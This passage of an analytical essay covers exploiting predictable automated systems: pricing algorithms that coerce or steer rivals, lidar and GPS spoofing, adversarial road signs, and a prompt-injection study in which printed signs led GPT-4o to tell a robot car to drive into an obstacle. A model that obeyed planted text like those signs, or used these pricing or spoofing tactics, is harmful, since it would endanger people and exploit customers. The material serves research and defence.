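Hillenbrand and colleagues also asked language models to design the rules. When the models reasoned at length before answering, pairs of the same model often reached higher prices than people did. In a mixed pool of 75 pairs, the average price was 3.55, about the same as for people without help. The average was 5.20 when both models reasoned at length, but this figure comes from only 15 pairs.

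In this experiment, neither the people nor the models faced a rival that studied their rule before designing a response. Such a rival might cooperate with a matching rule or look for a way around it. A seller committed to a fast rule of its own might even use that rule to make the other seller's price cuts unprofitable, a tactic known as algorithmic coercion.

### Which games reward predictability

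In a two-player zero-sum game, the rival's best response leaves the actor with the least, so a rival predicting the actor correctly can never help the actor. In other games, predictability helps when the rival's most profitable reply to the actor's policy is also good for the actor. This requires some common interest, such as avoiding a crash or a price war. Larsen and Veiby shared no such interest with Timber Hill, because each krone they made on a trade came from the other side.

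A common interest isn't enough to make predictability helpful if the policy does nothing to protect its owner. Pedestrians and car owners both want to avoid a collision, but a car that always stops lets pedestrians cross without doing anything to prevent one. By contrast, a matching rule in the pricing experiment makes a price cut costly to the rival who makes it. Premise 2 is therefore weak where an automated policy gives rivals a visible reason to avoid harming its owner, and much stronger where the policy accommodates whatever they do.

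An owner who expects rivals to learn the policy can choose it with that in mind. In the game of chicken, the owner would publish a policy of going straight, unless someone else had already done so. But the law and ordinary decency rule out such a policy for a self-driving car, so its owner has to accept some exploitation or rely on fences and traffic enforcement.

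## How one seller exploits another's pricing rule

A seller whose rule matches its rival's price gives the rival a reason not to cut its price. If the seller can also react faster than the rival, it may be able to dictate both prices. Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, show how this tactic of algorithmic coercion could work even when the rival cares only about immediate profit and so would never collude tacitly. In the most extreme case, customers are worse off than if the two sellers had formed a cartel.

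The paper is theoretical and has not been peer reviewed. Brown and MacKay have reworded its abstract since the July 2025 version, but the main claims are the same.

### Speed and commitment

The model has two sellers with similar products. The slow seller can change its price once per period, for example at the start of each hour. The fast seller's program sets a price at the same time, then detects the slow seller's price and can respond before the period ends.

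The speed advantage, $\alpha$, is the share of the period in which the fast seller's price can reflect the slow seller's latest price. If the fast seller updates every 15 minutes and the slow seller every hour, the fast seller has to keep its opening price for a quarter of the hour, so $\alpha = 0.75$. At $\alpha = 0$ neither seller can respond within the period, and at $\alpha = 1$ the fast seller responds instantly.

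Commitment is the product $\beta\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the probability that the fast seller cannot rewrite its program at the start of a period and $\beta$ is how much it values profit in the next period compared with profit now. If periods last a day and the fast seller rewrites its program about once a month, $\gamma$ is about 0.97.

In Brown and MacKay's main example, a seller that charges $p$ while the other charges $q$ sells

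$$1 - 0.75p + 0.5q$$

units per period, at no cost. Under ordinary competition each charges 1 and earns 0.75. A cartel would charge 2 for both products, and each seller would earn 1.

### Why the slow seller doesn't undercut

The fast seller chooses target prices for itself, $p_a^*$, and for its rival, $p_b^*$. Its program opens each period at $p_a^*$ and stays there if the slow seller charges $p_b^*$. If the slow seller charges any other price $p$, the program switches to $R(p)$, the price that maximizes the fast seller's immediate profit. In the example, $R(p) = (2+p)/3$.

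The slow seller accepts its target price only if no other price would earn it more:

$$\pi_b(p_b^*, p_a^*) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,\pi_b(p, p_a^*) + \alpha\,\pi_b(p, R(p)) \quad \text{for every } p.$$

Here $\pi_b$ is the slow seller's profit, with its own price listed first. The right-hand side averages its profit before and after the program responds.

Suppose both targets are 2, the cartel price, and $\alpha = 0.75$. The slow seller earns 1 an hour if it cooperates. Its best alternative is to cut its price to 1.20. For 15 minutes it would earn at a rate of 1.32 an hour, because the fast seller would still be charging 2. The fast seller's program would then drop its price to about 1.07, and the slow seller's rate would fall to 0.76 for the other 45 minutes. The slow seller would average 0.90 over the hour, less than it earns by cooperating. If the program couldn't respond until the next hour,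 the slow seller could earn 1.33 by cutting its price to 1.33.

The fast seller has the same temptation. While the slow seller is charging 2, the fast seller could also earn 1.33 for an hour by cutting its price to 1.33. If the fast seller were free to do this, the slow seller would expect the cut and wouldn't charge 2. Committing to a pricing rule solves the problem by making it hard for the fast seller to cut its price this way. Human discretion would weaken the fast seller's position, much as it weakens a driver's position in chicken. Vendors of pricing software advertise the lack of discretion as a benefit. Brown and MacKay quote one description of a pricing tool as eliminating "any rash pricing decisions".

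### Commitment without speed helps the rival

Speed and commitment do little for the fast seller separately, but a great deal together.

| Fast seller's advantage | Fast seller's price | Slow seller's price | Fast seller's profit | Slow seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Full commitment, no speed | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Full speed, no commitment | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
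| Full speed and commitment | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 | 0.76 |
| Cartel, for comparison | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A seller that can commit to a price but has no speed advantage does best by committing to a somewhat higher price. Its rival then charges slightly less, attracts some of its customers and takes most of the gain. A seller that has speed but cannot commit takes most of the gain itself, because its slower rival has to choose a price knowing that the faster seller's program will undercut it.

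With both advantages, the fast seller gets 0.46 more than under ordinary competition, while the slow seller gets only 0.01 more. The slow seller's target price is above the cartel price because each customer it drives away may buy from the fast seller instead. Compared with a cartel's customers, customers here buy 0.98 units instead of 1 and pay slightly more on average.

The fast seller's advantages don't have to be perfect. With full commitment, it earns more than its share of cartel profits once $\alpha$ is above roughly 0.5. One repricing service that Brown and MacKay cite sells an hourly version and a premium version that reacts to competitors within 90 seconds. Against a rival that can change its price only once an hour, a 90-second delay gives an $\alpha$ of 0.975.

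This is a counterexample to premise 2 for the fast seller, whose program works because the slow seller can predict it. But the slow seller is predictable too. The fast seller can choose such extreme targets only because it knows the slow seller will always take the more profitable option, however small the difference.

### How robust is the threat?

In the extreme case, a slow seller that resented the arrangement could considerably reduce the fast seller's profit without losing any of its own. The slow seller earns 0.76 by charging 2.15, and it would earn the same by charging 1.14. The fast seller's program would respond to the lower price by charging 1.05, and the fast seller's profit would fall from 1.21 to 0.82. If the slow seller cut its price to 1.00, it would return both sellers to ordinary competition and lose only 0.01 in profit.

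The fast seller could guard against this by choosing targets that leave its rival with more profit. How much more would depend on how the rival felt about extortion. The model leaves this out, but people in experiments sometimes reject extortion even when accepting it would earn them more. The slow seller could also buy faster software. If the sellers reacted equally quickly, $\alpha$ would be zero and the fast seller would have only commitment, which helps its rival more than itself. Premise 3 is therefore doubtful for the slow seller if it can afford comparable software and get price data equally quickly.

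Coercion still works under several other changes to the model. It remains an equilibrium if the slow seller also cares about future profit. If the program just matches the slow seller's price instantly, the slow seller is in effect setting the price of both products, so it chooses the cartel price of 2. Even with ten slow rivals, the fast seller can keep prices about 18% above the competitive level.

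There is much less evidence from real markets. MacKay told the broadcaster WTOP that the research had not looked at which companies use the tactic, though he named online retailers and petrol stations as possibilities (Gelman, 2026, *What's 'algorithmic coercion'*). Retailers do differ in pricing speed, as the tactic requires. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) documented that some online retailers change prices more often than others and respond automatically to rivals. Among large retailers, the frequency ranged from once a week to several times an hour. The paper also cites a study of petrol retailing by Byrne and colleagues, in which a legal settlement stopped one retailer from quickly observing and reacting to rivals' prices. That study found that differences in pricing frequency raise prices, but it doesn't show that any retailer planned to coerce the others.

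### Steering a rival that learns

The slow seller in the main model understands the threat. A seller unaware of it can be even easier to influence, because the fast seller can change what the unaware seller learns from its own sales.

Brown and MacKay consider a slow seller that uses gradient learning. It tries a price, checks whether its profit went up or down, and moves its next price in the direction that seemed to raise it. It ignores the fast seller. If both sellers learned this way and set prices at the same time, they would end up at the competitive price of 1.

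The fast seller instead sets its price at a fixed fraction of the learner's. With instant reactions, the best fraction in the example is about 92%. When the learner raises its price by 0.10, the fast seller raises its own by about 0.09, so the learner loses fewer customers than it otherwise would. At a fixed competing price, each extra 1 on the learner's price would cost it 0.75 units of sales. Under the fast seller's rule, it costs the learner only

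$$0.75 - 0.5 \times 0.92 = 0.29 \text{ units.}$$

The learner's sales figures make its customers look less sensitive to price than they are. Suppose the learner raises its price from 1.00 to 1.10. If the fast seller kept charging 1.00, the learner's profit would fall from 0.750 to 0.743, and it would reverse the increase. Under the fast seller's rule, the learner's profit rises from 0.712 to 0.751, so it tries an even higher price. It stops at 1.73, when the fast seller is charging 1.60. The fast seller then earns 1.07 and the learner 0.87.

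In one simulation with $\alpha = 0.7$, prices settled after about 20 periods, which is less than a day if the learner changes its price every hour. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning programs took hundreds of thousands of periods. Random changes in demand made the learner's price more erratic, but on average it still reached the same level.

Baek and colleagues found that a similar misreading can happen by accident when sellers leave rivals' prices out of their demand estimates. The fast seller in this model causes it on purpose, and needs to know a good deal about demand to choose the right fraction. The result also relies on the learner using only its own prices and profits. A manager who compared the two price histories would quickly see that one seller was following the other, but might see no reason to interfere, since the learner earns more than the 0.75 it would get from ordinary competition.

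### Exploiting a long memory

The fast seller in that example keeps the same rule throughout. Deng, Schneider and Sivan showed in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that an exploiter can sometimes take much more from a mean-based learner by varying its behaviour. A small invented example shows how the learner's reasonable-looking rule can fail.

A shop uses a program to decide each morning whether to book a courier, but learns the day's fee only that evening. Each day, a delivery is equally likely to be worth 10 or 5 to the shop. The courier company has no costs and can't tell which value applies. The program books a courier whenever the average past fee is lower than the value of that day's delivery.

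With a constant fee, the company can earn at most about 5 a day. It can charge just under 5 and get a booking every day, or charge just under 10 and get a booking every other day on average. Over 150 days, either approach earns about 750.

But suppose the company knows the program's rule and charges nothing for 100 days, then 30 a day. The program keeps booking every day until the average fee reaches 5, which takes 20 days at the higher fee and earns the company 600. For the next 30 days the average is between 5 and 10, so the program books only the more valuable deliveries, and the company earns about another 450. Its total is 1,050, which is what all the deliveries were worth to the shop.

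The shop is left with nothing, but the program passes the usual test of regret because no single fixed choice for either kind of day would have done better. On days when a delivery was worth 10, always booking and never booking would both have left the shop with zero overall. On the other days, always booking would have lost money.

Raising the final fee makes the trick more profitable. If the final fee is 110 a day, the program stops booking altogether after ten days at that fee. By then the company has earned 825 over 110 days, or 7.5 a day. That equals the average value of a delivery, so the company has captured as much as the shop could have gained by booking every day for free. Braverman and colleagues use this pattern to show that a seller in an auction can extract the entire gain from trade.

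A shorter memory doesn't fix the problem. If the program averages only the last ten days' fees, the company can offer ten free days, charge 30 for four days, and repeat, earning about 6.4 a day indefinitely. A better fix would be for the program to refuse any booking without a quoted fee, so that it doesn't have to guess. A person would probably have stopped booking soon after the fee jumped from 0 to 30, although free trials that turn into expensive subscriptions suggest that people can be exploited in a similar way.

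### Choosing how fast to learn

A seller can also influence a rival's learning program through how fast its own program learns. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) found that learning faster can hurt a seller, whereas in Brown and MacKay's model reacting faster always helps.

They study two sellers that each choose between a high and a low price. Each cell lists the first seller's profit, then the second's.

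| | Second seller charges high | Second seller charges low |
|---|---|---|
| First seller charges high | 8, 8 | −3, 9 |
| First seller charges low | 9, −3 | −1, −1 |

The low price is more profitable whatever the other seller does. Each seller uses a program that starts with some probability of charging the high price and adjusts that probability in whichever direction raises profit. Both programs therefore end up charging the low price. The sellers choose only how fast their programs adjust, and they care about all the profit they make along the way.

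Adjusting as fast as possible may not be best. Switching to the low price gains a seller 1 if its rival's price is high (9 instead of 8) and 2 if its rival's price is low (−1 instead of −3). So when one program moves towards the low price, the other gains more by following and adjusts faster. A program that starts with a 90% chance of charging the high price cuts that chance almost twice as fast against a rival that always charges the low price as against one that also starts at 90%.

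In the paper's numerical example, the rival's learning rate is 1 and both programs start at 90%. The other seller's best learning rate is about 0.91, slightly lower than the rival's. By the paper's equations, a program that dropped to the low price at once would earn a total discounted profit of 2.07, compared with 2.52 for a program that learned at the rival's rate.

Whether a seller gains by learning slowly depends on the payoffs. If sellers gained more by undercutting a high price than by matching a low one, faster learning would always be more profitable, and each seller would try to learn faster than the other. Where slow learning is more profitable, both sellers may choose it, so customers pay high prices for longer even though each program follows a simple rule that will eventually lead to competition. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues conclude that regulators can't rely on that eventual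 competition. In their model, each seller has just two prices and knows the payoffs in advance, so the result shows only that an incentive to learn slowly can exist.

### A contest among pricing programs

These exploits require a lot of knowledge about the other seller. But in 2017 the organisers of a pricing conference ran a contest in which participants submitted programs without knowing how customers would behave or how the other programs worked. *Dynamic Pricing and Learning with Competition* (van de Geer, den Boer and colleagues, 2018) reports the results.

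Eight programs competed in 5,000 simulations. In each simulation, every pair of programs competed in a two-seller market, and all eight also competed in a single market. Each market ran for 1,000 periods. The programs received one another's past prices but only their own sales figures, and the organisers ranked them by their share of revenue.

The organisers were motivated by the concern that a strategy might beat simple rules but do much worse against sophisticated ones, which makes it hard to judge a pricing program by itself. No program did best in every setting, which supports the general concern. Programs that assumed a linear relationship between price and demand did very well against one opponent and poorly against seven. The programs that earned the most revenue relied heavily on customers who shop around for low prices, which made them more vulnerable to tougher competition.

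One program was among the hardest to outperform, even though a rival could have learned its simple rule from a short record of prices. It charged the lowest price from the previous period, or a little more if that price was unusually low by recent standards. It took 11 lines of code, whereas the longest entry took 1,010.

This is some evidence against premise 2, but only for rivals that haven't studied the particular program they face. The entrants faced seven unknown opponents, so none could design an attack on the 11-line rule beforehand. A large retailer that tracks the same competitors for years is much better placed to design one.

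### Project Nessie

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, says Amazon did something similar with a tool called Project Nessie. *Anticompetitive Interdependence in "Gullible" Pricing Algorithms* (Schwartz, 2026) summarises the FTC's complaint, which alleges that Nessie predicted how likely other online shops were to follow an Amazon price increase. When the likelihood was high, Nessie automatically raised Amazon's price, and it kept the price up if the others followed. The FTC says Amazon developed and used the tool for about a decade, sometimes pausing it to avoid detection, and made more than $1 billion in extra profit.

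Amazon denies this. According to PYMNTS's *Amazon Fails to Secure Early Victory in California Antitrust Case*, the company says the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" the tool, which Amazon stopped using several years ago. Amazon says the tool was meant to stop its price matching from driving prices down to unsustainable levels. The two accounts may partly describe the same behaviour, because a shop that wants to raise a price after a round of matching also benefits from knowing whether competitors will follow. The FTC and Amazon disagree about why Amazon used the tool and how far prices rose.

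The case has not reached trial. In September 2024 Judge John Chun refused to dismiss the FTC's claim about Nessie, but he dismissed some claims by US states that had joined the lawsuit (Fortune, 2024). Law360, a legal news service, reported in March 2025 that New Jersey and Pennsylvania had permanently lost their claims over the alleged price increases. The main trial is due to begin on 29 March 2027 (MLex, *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027*, 2025). In October 2026 Chun refused to postpone it again (Koenig, *Amazon Can't Push Back FTC Antitrust Trial*, 2026). A week later Amazon asked him to remove the Nessie claims from the case (Riley, *Amazon Seeks To Nix 'Project Nessie' Claims From FTC Suit*, 2026). In late November the two sides were still opposing each other's attempts to narrow the trial (Koenig, *FTC Says Amazon Can't Cut Delivery From Antitrust Trial*, 2026).

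If the FTC is right, Nessie is a large real-world example supporting premises 1 and 2. It would also differ from algorithmic coercion, in which a seller threatens to undercut a rival that doesn't raise its price. As the FTC describes it, Nessie looked for competitors whose existing rules would make them follow an increase without a threat.

Schwartz calls pricing rules "gullible" if they copy a competitor's price without considering anything else, and he says they are the most common and accessible kind for online retailers. In a well-known case, one Amazon bookseller's program set its price at 0.9983 times a competitor's, while the competitor's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each full round of updates raised both prices by about 27%, and a book about flies ended up at $24 million.

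Standard repricing tools let sellers set a maximum price, which would have limited how high the book's price rose. A maximum does less against a competitor that raises prices modestly, because the seller must leave room for ordinary increases in costs and demand. A learning program can also do well against a simple rule. Schwartz quotes *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Simple Rule-Based Pricing* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2022), which found that learning programs facing simple rules could push prices close to the monopoly level, higher than when learning programs face each other.

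The owner of a gullible program may have little reason to fix it. In Brown and MacKay's example market, a seller that always matches its rival's price earns 1 once the rival has raised both prices to 2, compared with 0.75 under ordinary competition. The rival profits from having learned the seller's policy, while customers pay the higher prices. Schwartz therefore proposes a legal duty for users of pricing programs to ensure the programs aren't unreasonably gullible, since owners can't be relied on to do so out of self-interest.

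## False inputs to autonomous sensors

Machines that sense the physical world can be manipulated through their inputs, much like a pricing program that acts on a price its competitor can set freely. A self-driving car acts on light, laser reflections and radio signals, all of which strangers can alter without touching the car.

An adversary can exploit a fully automated machine by making it misperceive, for example by altering a stop sign so that the software reads it as a speed limit sign. An adversary can also exploit a response they already know, even when the machine perceives correctly, as pedestrians do when they step in front of a car that always yields. Better perception helps against the first kind of exploit but not the second, and may even make the known response more dependable.

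### How small changes mislead a model

Researchers call a signal or object made to cause misperception an adversarial input. Let $f$ be a model that labels images, $x$ an image and $y$ its correct label. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that makes the model's error as large as possible:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

The loss $L$ measures how wrong the model's answer is, and $\Delta$ is the set of changes the attacker can make. For a digital image, $\Delta$ might contain only changes too faint to see. For a road sign, it might contain the patterns that fit on a few stickers.

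A simplified example shows how changes too small to notice can make a program miss a stop sign. The program takes an image of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each brightness by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and reports a stop sign if the total is above zero. One photo of a stop sign scores 0.8. Changing one pixel's brightness by an unnoticeable 0.01 moves the total by only 0.0001. But an attacker who knows the weights can brighten or darken each pixel so that every change lowers the total. Together, these changes lower it by 1, to −0.2, and the program no longer reports a stop sign. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by about 0.01.

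Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an explanation like this in 2014. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but they often behave like one under small changes to their input. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues added that models rely on some patterns that help label ordinary images but mean nothing to people. This would also help explain why attacks often transfer from one model to another.

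The physical world makes the attacker's task harder. A camera in a moving car sees a sign from changing distances and angles and in changing light. Printers get colours slightly wrong, and a camera may not pick up a very faint change at all. The attacker therefore needs a single change that works well on average:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[L\big(f(t(x+\delta)),\, y\big)\Big]$$

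Here $t$ stands for the viewing conditions, and $\mathbb{E}_t$ is the average over them. A change that works across these conditions usually has to be large enough for people to see. If the machine has several kinds of sensor, the attacker may have to fool more than one at once.

### Altered road signs

In the best-known demonstration, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, shaped like graffiti so that people would ignore them. A model trained on 17 common US road signs then labelled it a 45 mph speed limit sign in all 15 laboratory photos, taken from different distances and angles. The model made the same mistake in 84.8% of the video frames they sampled while driving towards the sign at up to 20 mph.

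The risk to an actual car was much less clear. The researchers had built the model, knew its inner workings and controlled how each image was cropped. With semi-random cropping, the success rate averaged about 70%. A car also has to detect a sign in the wider scene before it can label it. In reply to the work, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the altered signs did not fool standard detectors. Eykholt and colleagues soon reported that an improved version could fool a detector too. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial system.

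Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested how well such attacks carry over to cars on sale. They tried three published sign-hiding methods on four popular cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. Because they couldn't inspect the cars' software, they designed the stickers using publicly available models and relied on the attacks to transfer to the cars' systems. They tested 30 combinations of method, public model, car and sign, three times each.

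The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, which involved the same car, it hid a stop sign every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for their attacks on unfamiliar models.

Wang and colleagues think the cars' memory may be one reason. They showed each car a sign for as little as one second and then hid it. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory a minute later, and cleared it only after driving past the place where it had been. An attack on such a car has to work only once to make a false sign appear, but to hide a real sign it has to work at every moment when the car might recognise it.

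Over repeated looks, an attack that creates a false sign can succeed far more often than one that hides a real sign. If a car takes 20 independent looks, an attack that hides a sign in 90% of looks will hide it in all 20 only $0.9^{20} = 12\%$ of the time. An attack that makes a false sign appear in 10% of looks will succeed at least once $1 - 0.9^{20} = 88\%$ of the time.

But memory doesn't explain which attacks failed in these tests. The one car without this kind of memory resisted every attack, while the car that failed to detect its stop sign had it. A simpler explanation is that the cars' software differs from the public models the researchers used to design the stickers. The tests were also limited to cars driving at 5 mph on a sunny rooftop car park, and the researchers had to recreate the attacks because the original code wasn't public. They didn't test false signs, which the cars'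 memory could make more dangerous.

These failures weaken premise 1 when the attacker knows nothing about the car's software. But an attacker can buy or rent the car and practise on it, as researchers did with the airport scanner. The two successful combinations worked in all three runs, so an attack that works on one car may work reliably on every car with the same software.

### Objects that lidar misses or invents

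Many self-driving vehicles use lidar, a sensor that sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to map the distances to surrounding surfaces as a cloud of points. An attacker with a laser can add false points to the cloud or drown out the real reflections. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) explains that such an attack is hard to sustain against a moving vehicle, because the attacker must aim and time the laser precisely and keep it on the sensor continuously.

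A well-equipped team has fed false inputs to the lidar of a moving car. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues in February 2025, describes a roadside device that can track a lidar from 110 metres away. On a private road, the device hid a pedestrian from the lidar of a car travelling at 60 km/h. It succeeded at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres from the pedestrian, about the car's braking distance at that speed.

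A person drove the car in that test. The team also ran slower tests with self-driving software in control. At up to 5 km/h, the vehicle crashed into an inflatable car that the device had hidden. At 15 km/h, it stopped for a wall that didn't exist.

Newer lidars are harder to fool. Some vary the timing of their pulses at random, which defeats attacks that depend on knowing exactly where the lidar is scanning. Others send pulses in a distinctive pattern, or fingerprint, and ignore reflections that don't match. Sato and colleagues adapted their attack to a fingerprinting lidar, and at 60 km/h it still hid the pedestrian every time from more than 40 metres away. At 20 to 30 metres the success rate fell to 50%. Even without an attack, though, the detector found the pedestrian only 49% of the time at that distance, so the attack may have made no difference there.

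Manufacturers added both features to stop lidars interfering with one another, so the extra security cost them almost nothing. This counts against premise 3. They can make the fingerprint only so complex, because a more complex one needs more laser power, which could harm people's eyes.

Better software helps with missing objects but not with phantom ones. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of real drives to simulate attacks on nine lidar detectors.

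| Detector's accuracy on ordinary driving data | Missed a real vehicle under the widest removal attack | Accepted a dense phantom vehicle at a fixed spot |
|---|---|---|
| Highest of the nine | 50% | 50% |
| Lowest of the nine | 77% | 32% |

Zhang and colleagues suspect that a common training method is responsible. Developers often copy vehicles from one recorded scene and paste them into another to give the detector more examples. The pasted vehicles may appear where a real lidar couldn't have seen them, so the detector learns to accept objects that don't fit the scene, such as phantoms. One detector also used camera images, but it still accepted the phantom 37% of the time. The team has not checked these rates against real attack hardware.

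A false reading causes a crash only if the error gets through the rest of the car's software. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks, hiding an object can lead to a collision if the car gives lidar more weight than its other sensors and the attack continues with few interruptions while the object is close. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) proposes attacking the camera and lidar together to get around the other sensors.

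*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) showed that attackers can create phantom obstacles or conceal real ones with ordinary mirrors instead of a laser. *MirrorGuard* (2026), a software defence that followed within about a year, removed 96% of a phantom vehicle's points from real recordings and left almost all genuine points alone. In simulated drives, no car using it stopped for a phantom. These results concern a known attack, and a new one may still get through, as happened with KataGo.

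A vehicle can also use lidar to locate itself, by matching the point cloud to a stored map. *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) used false points to shift a vehicle's estimated position by more than 4.2 metres, which is wider than a typical lane. The attack was weakest in places with many distinctive features, such as city streets. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) overcame this weakness, but it also presented a defence that uses inertial sensors, which measure the vehicle's own movement and are already fitted to many vehicles. If the lidar data imply a movement that these sensors didn't register, the software can reject it.

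### False positions at sea and in the air

Attacks on signs and lidar have mostly stayed in research, but false navigation signals already affect thousands of ships and aircraft. A GPS receiver calculates its position from the time satellite signals take to arrive. These signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them (spoofing). A spoofer doesn't need to study any particular ship, because civilian receivers all respond to the same publicly documented signals.

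Armed forces use both methods to throw drones and missiles off course, and most of the civilian ships and aircraft affected are bystanders. On 28 February 2026, the day the United States and Israel first struck Iran, interference disrupted navigation on more than 1,100 commercial ships in the region, according to the shipping analysts Windward (Hunt, 2026, *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*). Some ships appeared to be at airports or at a nuclear power plant. Windward counted more than 1,650 affected ships on 7 March (Shukla, 2026, *GPS Jamming Explained*). Another firm, Lloyd's List Intelligence, counted only 655 up to 3 March, so the two firms probably used different definitions.

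GPS spoofing extends beyond a single war. A Georgia Tech study of 367,000 ships identified 22 spoofing hot spots, according to RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026), a post by a group that campaigns for backups to GPS.

Estimates for aviation also depend on what people count. The International Civil Aviation Organization recorded 36,253 interference events between January 2023 and September 2024, or about 1,700 a month. A separate working group estimated that spoofing affected 41,000 flights in one month. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* gives both figures. Hunt (2026), *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, cites a more recent estimate of around 900 flights a day from a researcher who tracks such incidents.

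These figures show that attackers can reach the sensors with false signals on a huge scale, which is only the first step towards exploiting the machine's response. They do not measure how often a false signal misled a crew or an autopilot.

### Signs that give orders

Some experimental robots and vehicles use vision-language models, which take in images and text and respond in text. Because these models can read, an attacker can try to direct them with a written sign. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this on GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 in *CHAI*.

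In one test, a small robot car faced an obstacle, so the right decision was to stop. Without a sign, GPT-4o told the car to go ahead about 4% of the time. With a printed sign telling it to proceed, the rate rose to 88% when the sign was on the obstacle and 93% when it was off to the side. In a simulator, a drone had to choose between a clear roof and one covered in debris. It always chose the clear roof until the researchers put up a sign saying the other roof was safe. It then chose the roof with debris 92% of the time.

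GPT-4o correctly identified the obstacle and the risk of a collision if the robot car moved forward, but then treated the sign as evidence that it was safe to proceed. The attack therefore exploits a known response to a correct perception, so a sharper camera wouldn't prevent it. On scenes that the researchers hadn't used to design the signs, the attack succeeded 71% to 91% of the time against GPT-4o, depending on the task, and 51% to 67% against InternVL2.5. Burbano and colleagues attribute the gap to GPT-4o's superior text recognition.

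The signs needed careful design. In the landing task, signs with well-chosen wording in plain black and white succeeded 26% of the time against GPT-4o, and carefully choosing the colours too raised this to 73%. The attackers in these tests could also query the model in advance and knew its operator's instructions. Newer models have since replaced both of those tested, so these success rates may not apply to current models.

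An operator could tell the model to ignore all writing, but the vehicle would then ignore a genuine notice that a bridge was closed. A trader who stops reading the order book likewise loses genuine information. Burbano and colleagues suggest filters and further training instead, but did not test them.

People follow false signs too. In another of the tests, a sign reading "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" on a civilian car led the model to identify it as a police car, and some people might make the same mistake. But few drivers would run into a stopped vehicle because of a sign on its back.

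### Decoys and disguises in war

Deceiving a sensor is most clearly worthwhile in war, where one side's mistake is usually the other's gain. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a trial in which engineers spent several days training a robot's software to detect people, using a group of US Marines as examples. The software then failed to detect any of the eight Marines who tried to reach the robot unnoticed. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one stripped a fir tree and walked disguised as the tree.

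The system had learned to recognise people walking normally, and the Marines did things that were not in its training data. In the terms of the first section, they won by novelty. A human sentry would probably have been suspicious of a cardboard box crossing open ground, even without knowing what was inside. However, this was an informal test of early software, so it is weak evidence of how often a finished system would fail.

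People are easier to deceive when they are far away and a decoy looks like something they expect to find. During NATO's air campaign over Kosovo in 1999, Serbian forces made fake guns from logs and truck wheels, and stretched plastic sheeting across a river to look like a bridge. Although people made the targeting decisions, NATO aircrews repeatedly bombed such decoys. US officials said after the war that NATO had destroyed about 120 tanks. In May 2000, John Barry and Evan Thomas reported in *Newsweek* that US Air Force investigators on the ground had found only 14. NATO disputed such low figures, Serbian forces may have removed some wrecks, and decoys explain only part of the difference.

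Decoys have also worked in Ukraine. In August 2022, the *Washington Post* reported Ukrainian officials' claim that wooden copies of US rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. The officials had an interest in making the decoys sound effective. But the method is plausible, because Russian drones photographed what looked like valuable targets and the attackers had little time to check before a real launcher would have moved.

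Some disguises work better on software than on people. Russian forces have laid car tyres on the wings of parked bombers. A person looking at a picture of one would still see an aircraft, but Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that tyres on the wings make it hard for many image-recognition models to identify an aircraft.

Other decoys work even when radar correctly detects an approaching drone. An Associated Press investigation in November 2024 reported that Russia was sending cheap, unarmed drones alongside armed ones. If the defenders shoot at every drone, they use up ammunition on harmless ones, but if they hold back, an armed one may get through. A human crew that can't tell the drones apart faces the same choice as an automated system.

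### Can a person catch the mistake in time?

A person can catch a machine's mistake only if they have an independent view of what is happening. Someone looking through the windscreen would see a pedestrian hidden from the lidar, but someone watching the lidar's output would not.

Supervising drivers also need time to intervene. At 60 km/h, a car covers about 17 metres a second. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and the car then needs 20 metres to brake, the driver has to start reacting at least 45 metres before the pedestrian. In the test by Sato and colleagues, the pedestrian was missing from the lidar's view at 70 metres. That would leave the driver about 1.5 seconds to notice that the car wasn't slowing down. An attentive driver might manage this, but one who had come to trust the car and looked away probably would not.

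Ships usually allow more time to decide, but that doesn't guarantee a good decision. In May 2025 the container ship MSC Antonia seemed to jump hundreds of miles south on its navigators' screens while crossing the Red Sea. The crew became disoriented and the ship ran aground, according to Down To Earth's *When GPS lies at sea*, and the salvage took more than five weeks. In January 2026 the displayed positions of at least seven ships off California jumped, probably because of GPS testing. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) reports that all of them reached port safely, but the weather was clear. In fog, the crews would have had fewer ways to check where they were.

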